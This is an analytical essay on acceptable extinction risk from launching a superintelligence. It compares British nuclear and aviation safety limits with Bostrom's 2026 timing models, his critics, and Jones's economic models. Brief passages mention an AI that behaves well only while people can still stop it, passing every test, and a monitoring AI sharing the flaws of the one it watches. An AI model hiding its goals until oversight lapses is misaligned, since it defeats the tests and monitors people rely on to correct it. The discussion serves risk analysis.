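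HSE's criterion can be extended to other numbers of deaths by assuming how quickly the limit should fall as the toll rises. If N is the number of deaths and a is a measure of how strict the rule is, then

yearly limit = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)^a

If a is 1, the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills twice as many people must be half as likely. For eight billion deaths, the calculation is

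(1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ 8,000,000,000) = 1 in 800 billion per year

This is an extrapolation that no regulator has adopted. The next table shows how much it depends on a.

| Rule | Limit for 1,000 deaths | Limit for eight billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The number of deaths makes no difference (a = 0) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Twice the deaths, half the limit (a = 1) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 800 billion |
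| Twice the deaths, a quarter of the limit (a = 2) | 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 10^20 |

Other British figures do little to settle the value of a. In 1988, HSE thought a whole program of modern reactors would be just tolerable if it caused one accident in 10,000 years that killed 100 to 1,000 people. That fits an a of exactly 1 if the accident kills 100 people, but only about 0.23 if it kills 1,000. The lower value would make the limit for eight billion deaths about 1 in 400,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because the 1988 figure covers many reactors and the other covers a single site.

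HSE warned that the Canvey criterion might not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to extinction is a large extrapolation. Still, a limit that falls in proportion to the number of deaths is hard to call extreme, since it gives a death in a large disaster no more weight than a death in a small one. The resulting limit of 1 in 800 billion a year is about a thousand times looser than the 1 in 10^15 that Kent derived for colliders from the rules on nuclear waste. A factory takes its permitted risk every year, whereas a project launches an AI once. But even if the project were allowed 40 years' worth of risk at once, its risk would have to stay below 1 in 20 billion.

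### What testing can and cannot establish

Nobody can show by testing alone that a system meets limits like these. If a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is

e^(−r × T)

A system that fails at a rate of one in a billion per hour has about a 37 percent chance of running for a billion hours without a failure. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours, which would take more than 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. If they changed the design after a failure, they would have to start again.

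A clean record is also weak evidence about a future much longer than the test. Suppose that, before the test, engineers consider every possible failure rate equally likely. If the system then runs for x hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours is x ÷ (x + t). After one year without failure, the chance of a second is only 50 percent, and after nine, the chance of a tenth is 90 percent. Engineers can claim a higher chance only if they know something about the system besides its record.

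HSE faced this problem with the software that shuts down reactors. Such software can receive too many combinations of signals for anyone to test them all. In 1992 HSE thought that the best anyone could justifiably claim for it was about one failure in 10,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. About 30,000 representative demands without a failure would support that claim with 95 percent confidence. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something the plant needs to be safe, a weakness the Friendly AI plan shared.

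Reactor designers therefore back up the software with a simpler, hardwired system. If each system fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail only once in 100 million. But if 1 percent of the software's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, both fail about once in a million demands. If half do, both fail about once in 20,000, and the backup has only halved the risk. This is why the FAA tells aircraft manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a lightning strike, a mistake in the specification or a maintenance error.

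Engineers also rely on their understanding of the physics of most of the parts, and they add margins of strength for conditions they cannot foresee. Many components resemble ones that have flown for years, and the FAA accepts that service experience as evidence if the conditions are comparable.

When something does go wrong, investigators can find out why, and designers can change the next system. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in the United States, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff removed one safety device after another to run an experiment. HSE used these accidents to examine how people can defeat several safeguards at once. It noted that modern reactors need no human action for the first half hour after a shutdown, which gives operators time to think.

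HSE allowed for errors in its model. It calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity was about one in a million per year, but judged that the true figure might be up to ten times higher because the calculation left out factors such as some human mistakes. HSE could keep this correction modest because engineers understood most of how a reactor behaves.

### How far the comparison holds for a Friendly AI

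A Friendly AI project that has one irreversible launch would lack most of these supports. Its builders could use a second AI to monitor the first, but two AIs with similar training might share the same flaw. Service experience would come from weaker systems, which might behave well only because people could still stop them. Nobody could evacuate to safety or investigate the failure afterward. If a single mistake in the AI's goals would kill everyone, the FAA's rule against single failures would prohibit the design, however low the estimated probability of that mistake. These objections are weaker if AI develops gradually, as Hanson expected, because builders could then learn from failures much as aircraft designers do.

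Ordinary limits may also be too strict for such a project. HSE lists jobs, cheaper production and electricity among the benefits for which people tolerate industrial risks. A superintelligence that cured most diseases would offer much more, so people might reasonably tolerate more risk to get it. HSE also recognizes that the tolerable level of risk may differ between war and peace.

How much risk is acceptable also depends on the alternative. If the FAA refuses to certify a new airliner, passengers can usually take an older one, but refusing to build a Friendly AI may leave humanity exposed to other serious dangers. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, or about 5 percent over 50 years, and a Friendly AI would remove them but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at launch. A limit of 1 in 800 billion would forbid the launch even though launching would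 lower the total risk. But if five more years of work would cut the launch risk to 0.1 percent, waiting would bring the total down to about 0.6 percent, and the team should wait. The duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable would also require this.

Nuclear regulation has a milder version of this problem. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* estimates that one of the new reactors at Hinkley Point could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, and notes that burning gas also harms people's health. Regulators cannot count these benefits when they decide on an individual plant, but the review argues that the government should consider them when it defines tolerable risk.

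The review also found that reducing the risk at one site can increase it at another, because each operator has a legal duty only for the hazards it controls. AI companies argue similarly that their own restraint would leave the field to a more reckless rival. For the defense and decommissioning sectors, the review recommends that one body oversee the risks of all the operators together. It does not suggest that each operator decide for itself how much extra risk to take for the good of the whole. This remedy is much harder to apply to AI developers in different countries, because they have no such body above them.

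### Whether AI experts would borrow these limits

Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked AI experts about this in September and October 2024 for their paper *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people, mostly from a network of policy experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some.

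| Statement about risk thresholds for AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
| They should draw on existing thresholds from other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
| They should draw on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| They should draw on an analysis of costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| They should reflect the risks people seem to accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Thresholds from other industries might not be applicable to AI | 0.82 |
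| It is hard to set and evaluate thresholds without reliable ways to estimate risk | 1.23 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |

Participants mildly supported adapting risk limits from other industries, and gave slightly more support to the warning that those limits might not apply. The two views are compatible, because the first is about adapting the limits and the second is only that they might not fit. The low rating for comparisons with everyday risks is more surprising, since HSE used such comparisons to set its limits.

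Participants supported the British structure more than any particular source of numbers. They agreed that some risks should be unacceptable (1.25) and others broadly acceptable (0.91), and that companies should reduce risks in between as far as reasonably practicable (0.90). They strongly agreed that a company whose system exceeds a risk threshold should examine it further before releasing it (1.49). But they were evenly balanced (0.00) on the statement that such a threshold should not be a strict rule because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. Schuett and colleagues call the results suggestive and note that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The survey also covered many kinds of harm from AI, so it does not show how much extinction risk participants would tolerate.

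In established risk management, an organization decides how much risk is acceptable before it estimates the risk, so that it cannot adjust the limit to suit the result. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety practices emerging for the most capable general-purpose AI systems often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it. Most standards for managing AI risks predate these systems and address AI with a narrow purpose.

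A general-purpose AI is also harder to analyze than an aircraft. An airliner's designers know what it is for and can list the ways its systems might fail. What an AI can do depends on the instructions people give it and the tools and other systems they connect it to. Ziosi and colleagues think the methods for anticipating its misuse are immature. Without a reasonably complete list of failures, AI developers cannot divide an overall limit among them, as the Concorde officials did with their 100 possible failures.

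## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive now

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He thinks refusing superintelligence is not a safe option for people alive now, because they will all then die of something else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he calculates how large a risk of extinction they should accept for a chance to avoid dying.

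Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some opponents compare it to Russian roulette, in which someone who declines to play stays healthy. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk each day of a fatal heart attack, and that risk adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health. The patient might wait for a more skillful surgeon, but could die while waiting.

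About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom expects a superintelligence with good goals to cure diseases and restore the old to youthful health, so each day of delay would mean deaths it could have prevented. He takes a person-affecting view in the paper, so only people now alive count, and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model offers two options, launching at once or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07 percent. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

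(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. This is the break-even risk with success worth 1,400, catastrophe 0 and the alternative 40.

The limit depends heavily on what medicine achieves. If success adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, it falls to about 33 percent. In general, let m0 be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m1 the rate after a successful launch, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Launching at once is better than never launching when

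x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

| Life expectancy after success | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

When a reader objected to the 97 percent, Bostrom replied that the model "is not meant to show" that such a risk is acceptable. It shows only that a launch would raise life expectancy under these assumptions. It also compares launching with never launching, although builders can usually wait.

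The reader's objection started from a footnote where Bostrom defines x as the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, the model gives the same value to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, yet it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom's reply appealed to values that the model leaves out. He said that the second plan has very unequal results, and that killing people to carry out a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance.

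### When to launch

A second model lets the builders wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk p falls at a steady relative rate k. Waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by k × p per year. But people die at the rate m0 while they wait, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of a very long life. In return, everyone gets another year of ordinary life, which is worth m1 of a life after a successful launch (one year in 1,400). The gains from waiting equal the losses when

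k × p + m1 = m0 × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

p = (m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + k)

The builders should wait while the risk is above this level, and launch at once if it starts below it. Bostrom's Appendix A gives the same rule as a waiting time. If the risk starts at p0, the best time to launch is

t = (1 ÷ k) × ln(p0 × (m0 + k) ÷ (m0 − m1))

After t years the risk is p0 × e^(−k × t), and putting this time into that expression gives the launch risk above.

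Bostrom sets m0 at 1 in 40, or 0.025, and m1 at 1 in 1,400, or about 0.0007. His yearly percentages need converting, because k is a continuous rate. A risk that falls by 10 percent a year has a k of −ln(0.9), about 0.105, and one that falls by 50 percent a year has a k of about 0.693. The launch risks are

10% a year: (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105) ≈ 18.6%

50% a year: (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.693) ≈ 3.4%

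A project that starts at 20 percent should therefore wait about eight months in the first case and 2.6 years in the second. These times match the paper's.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
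| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who reran the model found the misprint, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly. If the risk falls quickly, the builders soon finish most of the useful work. If it hardly falls at all, waiting gains them almost nothing, and an immediate launch can be the best choice in the model even when the risk is very high.

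Yudkowsky made a similar comparison in his 2001 fallback condition, but the only downside of waiting he counted was the danger that something else would destroy the world. Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths, which are far more common, and this is why so much risk is acceptable in his model.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 percent of the world's population, but the model assumes 2.5 percent, because it derives a constant death rate from an average of 40 remaining years of life. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise with age. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the launch risk for 10 percent yearly progress drops from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent, so a project that starts at 20 percent would wait for years instead of months. As the people now alive aged, each further year of waiting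 would bring more deaths among them than the one before.

### Impatience, caution and the worst-off

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one now. Discounting removes most of the value of a 1,400-year life. If safety never improves, the highest risk at which launching beats never launching falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. With 10 percent yearly progress in safety, the launch risk falls from 18.6 percent to about 15 percent.

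If life after a successful launch is also better, impatience can have the opposite effect, because people want the better life sooner. Suppose it is twice as good, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent then shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But with a 3 percent discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34 percent. Above that, waiting improves people's chances of reaching that future enough to justify the delay.

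People also dislike gambling with their lives, and few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. Bostrom allows for this by raising the total value of a life to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with these preferences would take the bet only with at least a 60 percent chance of winning. If life after success is twice as good, the discount rate is 3 percent, and the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, this caution lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 percent.

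This is a mild form of caution, because the value of a longer life still grows without limit. On the undiscounted numbers, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, which lowers the 97 percent limit only to 93 percent. For some people, the value may level off. If 40 more years would give them 90 percent of the most value any lifespan could have, they should never accept more than a 10 percent risk for a longer life, however long. Bostrom's figures come from studies of ordinary lifespans, which are weak evidence of how anyone would value a thousand extra years.

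The best time to launch also differs from person to person. With 10 percent yearly progress, the formula gives a launch risk of about 48 percent for someone who can expect 10 more years and 13 percent for someone who can expect 60. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of social welfare do, usually favors an earlier launch.

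An exception is the view that someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. On this view the best launch date moves later, because the young could lose the decades they would normally have had, and years beyond those add little. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

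### Fast to capability, then a brief pause

In the models so far, safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom expects it to speed up once builders have an AI that could become a superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely. Researchers could then study the real system, increase its abilities slowly and use it to help with their work. They would make the easiest improvements first, so progress would later slow.

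In his main example, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, which cuts it by about 30 percent. It falls at 25 percent a year for the next year, which brings the total cut to nearly half. It then falls at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and at 2 percent a year after that. The table uses the 5 percent version of this schedule, a 3 percent discount rate, the assumption that life is twice as good after success, and the caution described above. The last column applies his rates of progress to his recommended pauses.

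| Risk when the system first exists | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |

Bostrom advises moving quickly until the system exists and then being ready to slow down before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If a year of safety research is worth more with the real system than without it, getting the system sooner can be better than doing more research beforehand. Suppose the system would normally take 20 years to arrive, and the risk of launching it would start at 50 percent and fall by 5 percent a year during that time. If the builders could have the system at once, their best choice in the model would be to take it and launch after a pause of 1.3 years, at a risk of 26 percent. Keeping to the normal schedule would lower the launch risk to about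 10 percent, but in the model about 41 percent of the people now alive would die before the launch.

This result assumes that the burst of progress is just as large without the 20 years of preparation. But researchers might need the theory and tools from those years to learn anything from the finished system. The model also assumes the system cannot cause a catastrophe while they study it. If either assumption is false, the case for moving fast is much weaker.

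Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. The builders first treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 percent. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If they could run a test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent. They launch once the results are good enough, instead of on a fixed date.

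Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario it delays the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another it brings the launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, with a slightly higher risk. Bostrom adds that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. His model also assumes that a dangerous system will usually fail the tests. Yudkowsky feared an AI that behaves well only while people can still stop it. Such an AI would pass every test, and each pass would wrongly encourage its builders to launch.

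### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom thinks a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Research may move to secret projects or less careful countries. If governments exempt national security, research may move to the military, with less public oversight. If chips and algorithms keep improving while companies stop training large systems, AI ability could jump suddenly when the pause ends. A strict global pause could also require a control apparatus that pushes the world toward totalitarian rule.

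A temporary pause might never end. The people in charge will usually not be very old or very ill, so they may have personal reasons to extend it, and their successors may have the same reasons when the extension runs out.

He thinks it is less dangerous for a leading company to use up its own lead on safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is only a few months. That might cover the 3.6-month pause in the table, but not the 1.3-year pause his model recommends at higher risks. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to cooperate, which brings back many of the dangers he lists. He suggests, for example, that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, while inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle.

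These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them and leaves them out of his models. They are reasons to design a pause carefully. Whether they outweigh its benefits depends on how much risk the pause would remove, which could be a lot if the starting risk is anywhere near the levels in his tables.

### Leaving out future people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, objected in the comments on the paper that the choice of moral view settles the answer in advance. If only people now alive count, and only AI can save them from death, it follows that they should gamble almost everything on AI. He pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. In the simplest model, any gamble with a better than 3 percent chance of success would have been worth taking.

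Bostrom had already told another critic that he would not argue that this moral view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position, which might work like a parliament of several moral views, and that it is useful to study one part at a time. In his replies to Habryka, he pointed out that he had mostly taken the impersonal view in his earlier work, including a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying technology. He also argued that governments behave more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people give less weight to future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

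Another commenter defended Bostrom's approach, arguing that people are having fewer children, that most political debate concerns the living, and that people give up little for the distant future. The commenter also cited a survey in which participants, when asked directly, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This is good evidence that most people value future generations less than themselves and their families. It doesn't show that people give future generations no weight, as the model assumes.

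Giving even a little weight to future generations changes the answer considerably. The reader who found the misprint also reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy to make future generations more likely. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait lowered life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 18.6 percent to about 6 percent. The sacrifice would be uneven, however, because in the model about a quarter of the people now alive would die during the wait.

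*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier weighed the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

### The assumed medical gains

The exact number of years hardly matters once it is large, though several commenters found the figure of 1,400 arbitrary. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, the launch risk is 18.6 percent for 1,400 years and 19.2 percent for an endless life. But if success adds only 20 years, the launch risk falls to about 6 percent, or to about 1 percent if safety improves by 50 percent a year.

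Other commenters pointed out that an AI could do worse than kill everyone, for instance by giving a few people permanent power over the rest. The model leaves out such outcomes and gives catastrophe a value of zero. If catastrophe had a value of minus 1,400 good years, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

The model's result also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90 percent. It might then make sense to launch in 50 years, because most people now alive could wait that long. If ordinary medicine achieved everything he expects from superintelligence, m0 would equal m1, and by the simple formula no launch risk would be worth taking for a longer life, though people might still accept some risk for a better one.

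One commenter complained that Bostrom models such a breakthrough but never estimates how likely it is. Replying to another commenter, Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, as would reliable ways to preserve people after death and revive them later. But he noted that longevity research has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone chooses preservation. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the medical research, and considered this another reason to pause late rather than early. He still gave no probability of a breakthrough, so his results apply mainly to a world in which only superintelligence can greatly extend life.

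### People who would refuse the operation

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out people's wishes and lets a social planner choose when to launch, whereas a heart patient can refuse surgery. Many people want their children to have happy lives or want the world not to end, and a count of healthy years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. He added that his paper considers people's concern for their relatives. He expects its effects to roughly cancel, because young people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake and old people may want a later one for their grandchildren's. He deferred the wish for humanity's survival to a future analysis of extinction risk.

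His reply answers the charge that he ignores the patient, but the comparison is also weak because a surgeon can operate on one person without operating on the next, while launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. The 80-year-old who would accept a 48 percent risk and the 20-year-old who would accept 13 percent would face the same launch date. A calculation of the average benefit does not show that one group may impose the risk on another.

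Consent is central to the mathematician Olle Häggström's criticism in *Full speed ahead!*, which objects that Bostrom never mentions it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds a superintelligence. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, he writes, which even he considers excessive. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom also has none showing that people would accept the far higher risks in his tables.

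Häggström also accuses Bostrom of arguing in a way that lets him retreat. In Häggström's view, readers will take the paper as a case for speed, but Bostrom can answer objections by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions." Yet he states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and he offers practical advice. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a case for speed, Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying on message. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared only the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting view but not his warning about policy.

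## Calculations that count economic growth and future generations

Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts only people who are alive now. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) counted everyone who might ever live and gave nearly the opposite advice, that a small gain in safety can justify an enormous delay. Economists have also taken into account how much a richer life is worth to people who already have enough to live on.

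### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom wanted to know how many lives humanity loses by waiting to settle other stars. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilization might get enough computing power from each star for 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs roughly 10^17. If a simulated person counts as a person, the supercluster could support

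10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

people at once. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 lives. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star. That still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion lives for every second of delay.

These numbers seem to call for the greatest possible haste. But a delay loses only the people who would have lived during it, and extinction loses all of them. Suppose the settled galaxies stay habitable for a billion years. A delay of d years then loses d billionths of the future, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point saves about a hundredth of it. The two are equal when

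d = 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years

The number of lives cancels out because it multiplies both sides, so the result would be the same if the supercluster could support only a thousand people. The result depends on how long the future lasts and how much its later years count. Bostrom assumes that future lives will be worth living, that their value adds up from person to person, and that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it. He thinks some discounting would not change the conclusion, but a constant discount rate of even 1 percent a year would overturn it. A danger that never goes away would also overturn it, because it makes a long future unlikely.

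| Assumption about the future | Longest delay worth accepting for a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|
| It lasts a billion years, and all years count equally | 10 million years |
| Humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction every year, with or without the delay | About 10 years |
| Each year counts 1 percent less than the year before | About 1 year |

The second row is close to an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad. According to Harris's *Summary*, Thorstad holds that reducing existential risks is important but not overwhelmingly so if the risks are severe, and that the case for reducing them is stronger if they are low. People who expect a vast future usually answer that the present danger is temporary. A Friendly AI that protected humanity from other threats could end that danger. But anyone who gives this answer needs a reason to think the danger would stay low for millions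 of years afterward.

Bostrom sums up his advice to utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, as "Minimize existential risk!" This advice supports waiting a very long time to launch a superintelligence, provided that the wait makes the launch safer and humanity survives until then. It doesn't support a permanent ban, because Bostrom also counts humanity's permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe. If people can reach the stars only with a superintelligence's help, never building one would lose almost as much as extinction.

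### Jones: how long to run a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk a society should accept for the sake of growth. In the simpler of his two models, an AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Society chooses how many years to run it, and if people survive, they keep the higher consumption afterward.

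The choice depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. US policymakers value a typical life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Let g be the growth rate, r the yearly extinction risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

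g > r × v

With Jones's numbers, g ÷ r is 10 and v starts at 6, so society should switch the AI on. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Society should switch the AI off when v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of one more dollar. If it is 2, the value falls to a quarter, and if it is 3, to an eighth.

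| Gamma | Years to run the AI | Consumption afterward, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g ÷ r is only 5. That is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever gamma is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures, but the comparison is useful because a change well within the range of expert disagreement moves the answer from running the AI for 40 years to never switching it on.

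People also have different amounts to gain. When gamma is 2, v falls to 2.5 for someone who consumes half as much as the average American. By Jones's formula, that person should want to run even the more dangerous AI for about five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent, while the average American should not want to run it at all. Jones expects such disagreements between rich and poor countries as well as within them. As with Bostrom's young and old patients, a single decision would apply to everyone.

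### Why longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or immediately becomes infinite, an extreme case that Jones includes to see how much risk wealth alone could justify. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

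| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7 percent when gamma is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling. If being dead is 0 and an average American's life today is 6, infinite consumption raises well-being only to 7. Moving from 6 to 7 forever would be worth a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to 7 anyway. In the model it supplies half of the gain, so the justified risk falls to 7 percent.

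Extra years of life have no such ceiling, because a second century is worth as much as the first except for discounting. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, after allowing for births. Adding the yearly death rate gives 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent with it, and the value of the future is proportional to one divided by this total. Longer lives alone therefore justify a risk of

1 − (1.5% ÷ 2%) = 25%

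Most of the difference between Jones's low figures and the 97 percent in Bostrom's 2026 paper comes from their assumptions about lifespan and discounting. Bostrom's simplest model has lives 35 times as long and no discounting. If Jones had used Bostrom's death rate of 0.07 percent a year after a successful launch, longer lives alone would justify a risk of about 46 percent.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk only if the AI leaves lifespans unchanged. In that case, with infinite consumption and a gamma of 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and it falls to zero as the discounting disappears. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

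The reason is that Jones holds the birth rate fixed. With fewer deaths, the population grows faster forever, and without much discounting those additional people make up most of the total. In Jones's second example, which doesn't involve permanently faster growth, the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long. The world then holds twice as many people, and someone who maximizes total well-being would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction for this. But if there is room for only a fixed number of people, longer lives mean fewer births, the total number of years lived stays the same, and the impersonal reason for the gamble disappears. People now alive would still have their own reasons to want it.

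Jones also leaves out the option of waiting, though he acknowledges that it may be best to delay the AI until research has made it safer. Accepting a 30 percent risk now might be better than never having the AI but much worse than having it ten years later at a 5 percent risk. He also notes that his calculation treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse.

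### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A society that expects someone to build the AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025) begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* by calculating that, if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of them.

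How much people should spend depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main case, AI poses a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that possible reduction. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8 percent of its output every year for the ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. This would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The calculation counts only people now alive. If they give some weight to a future population as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 percent of output.

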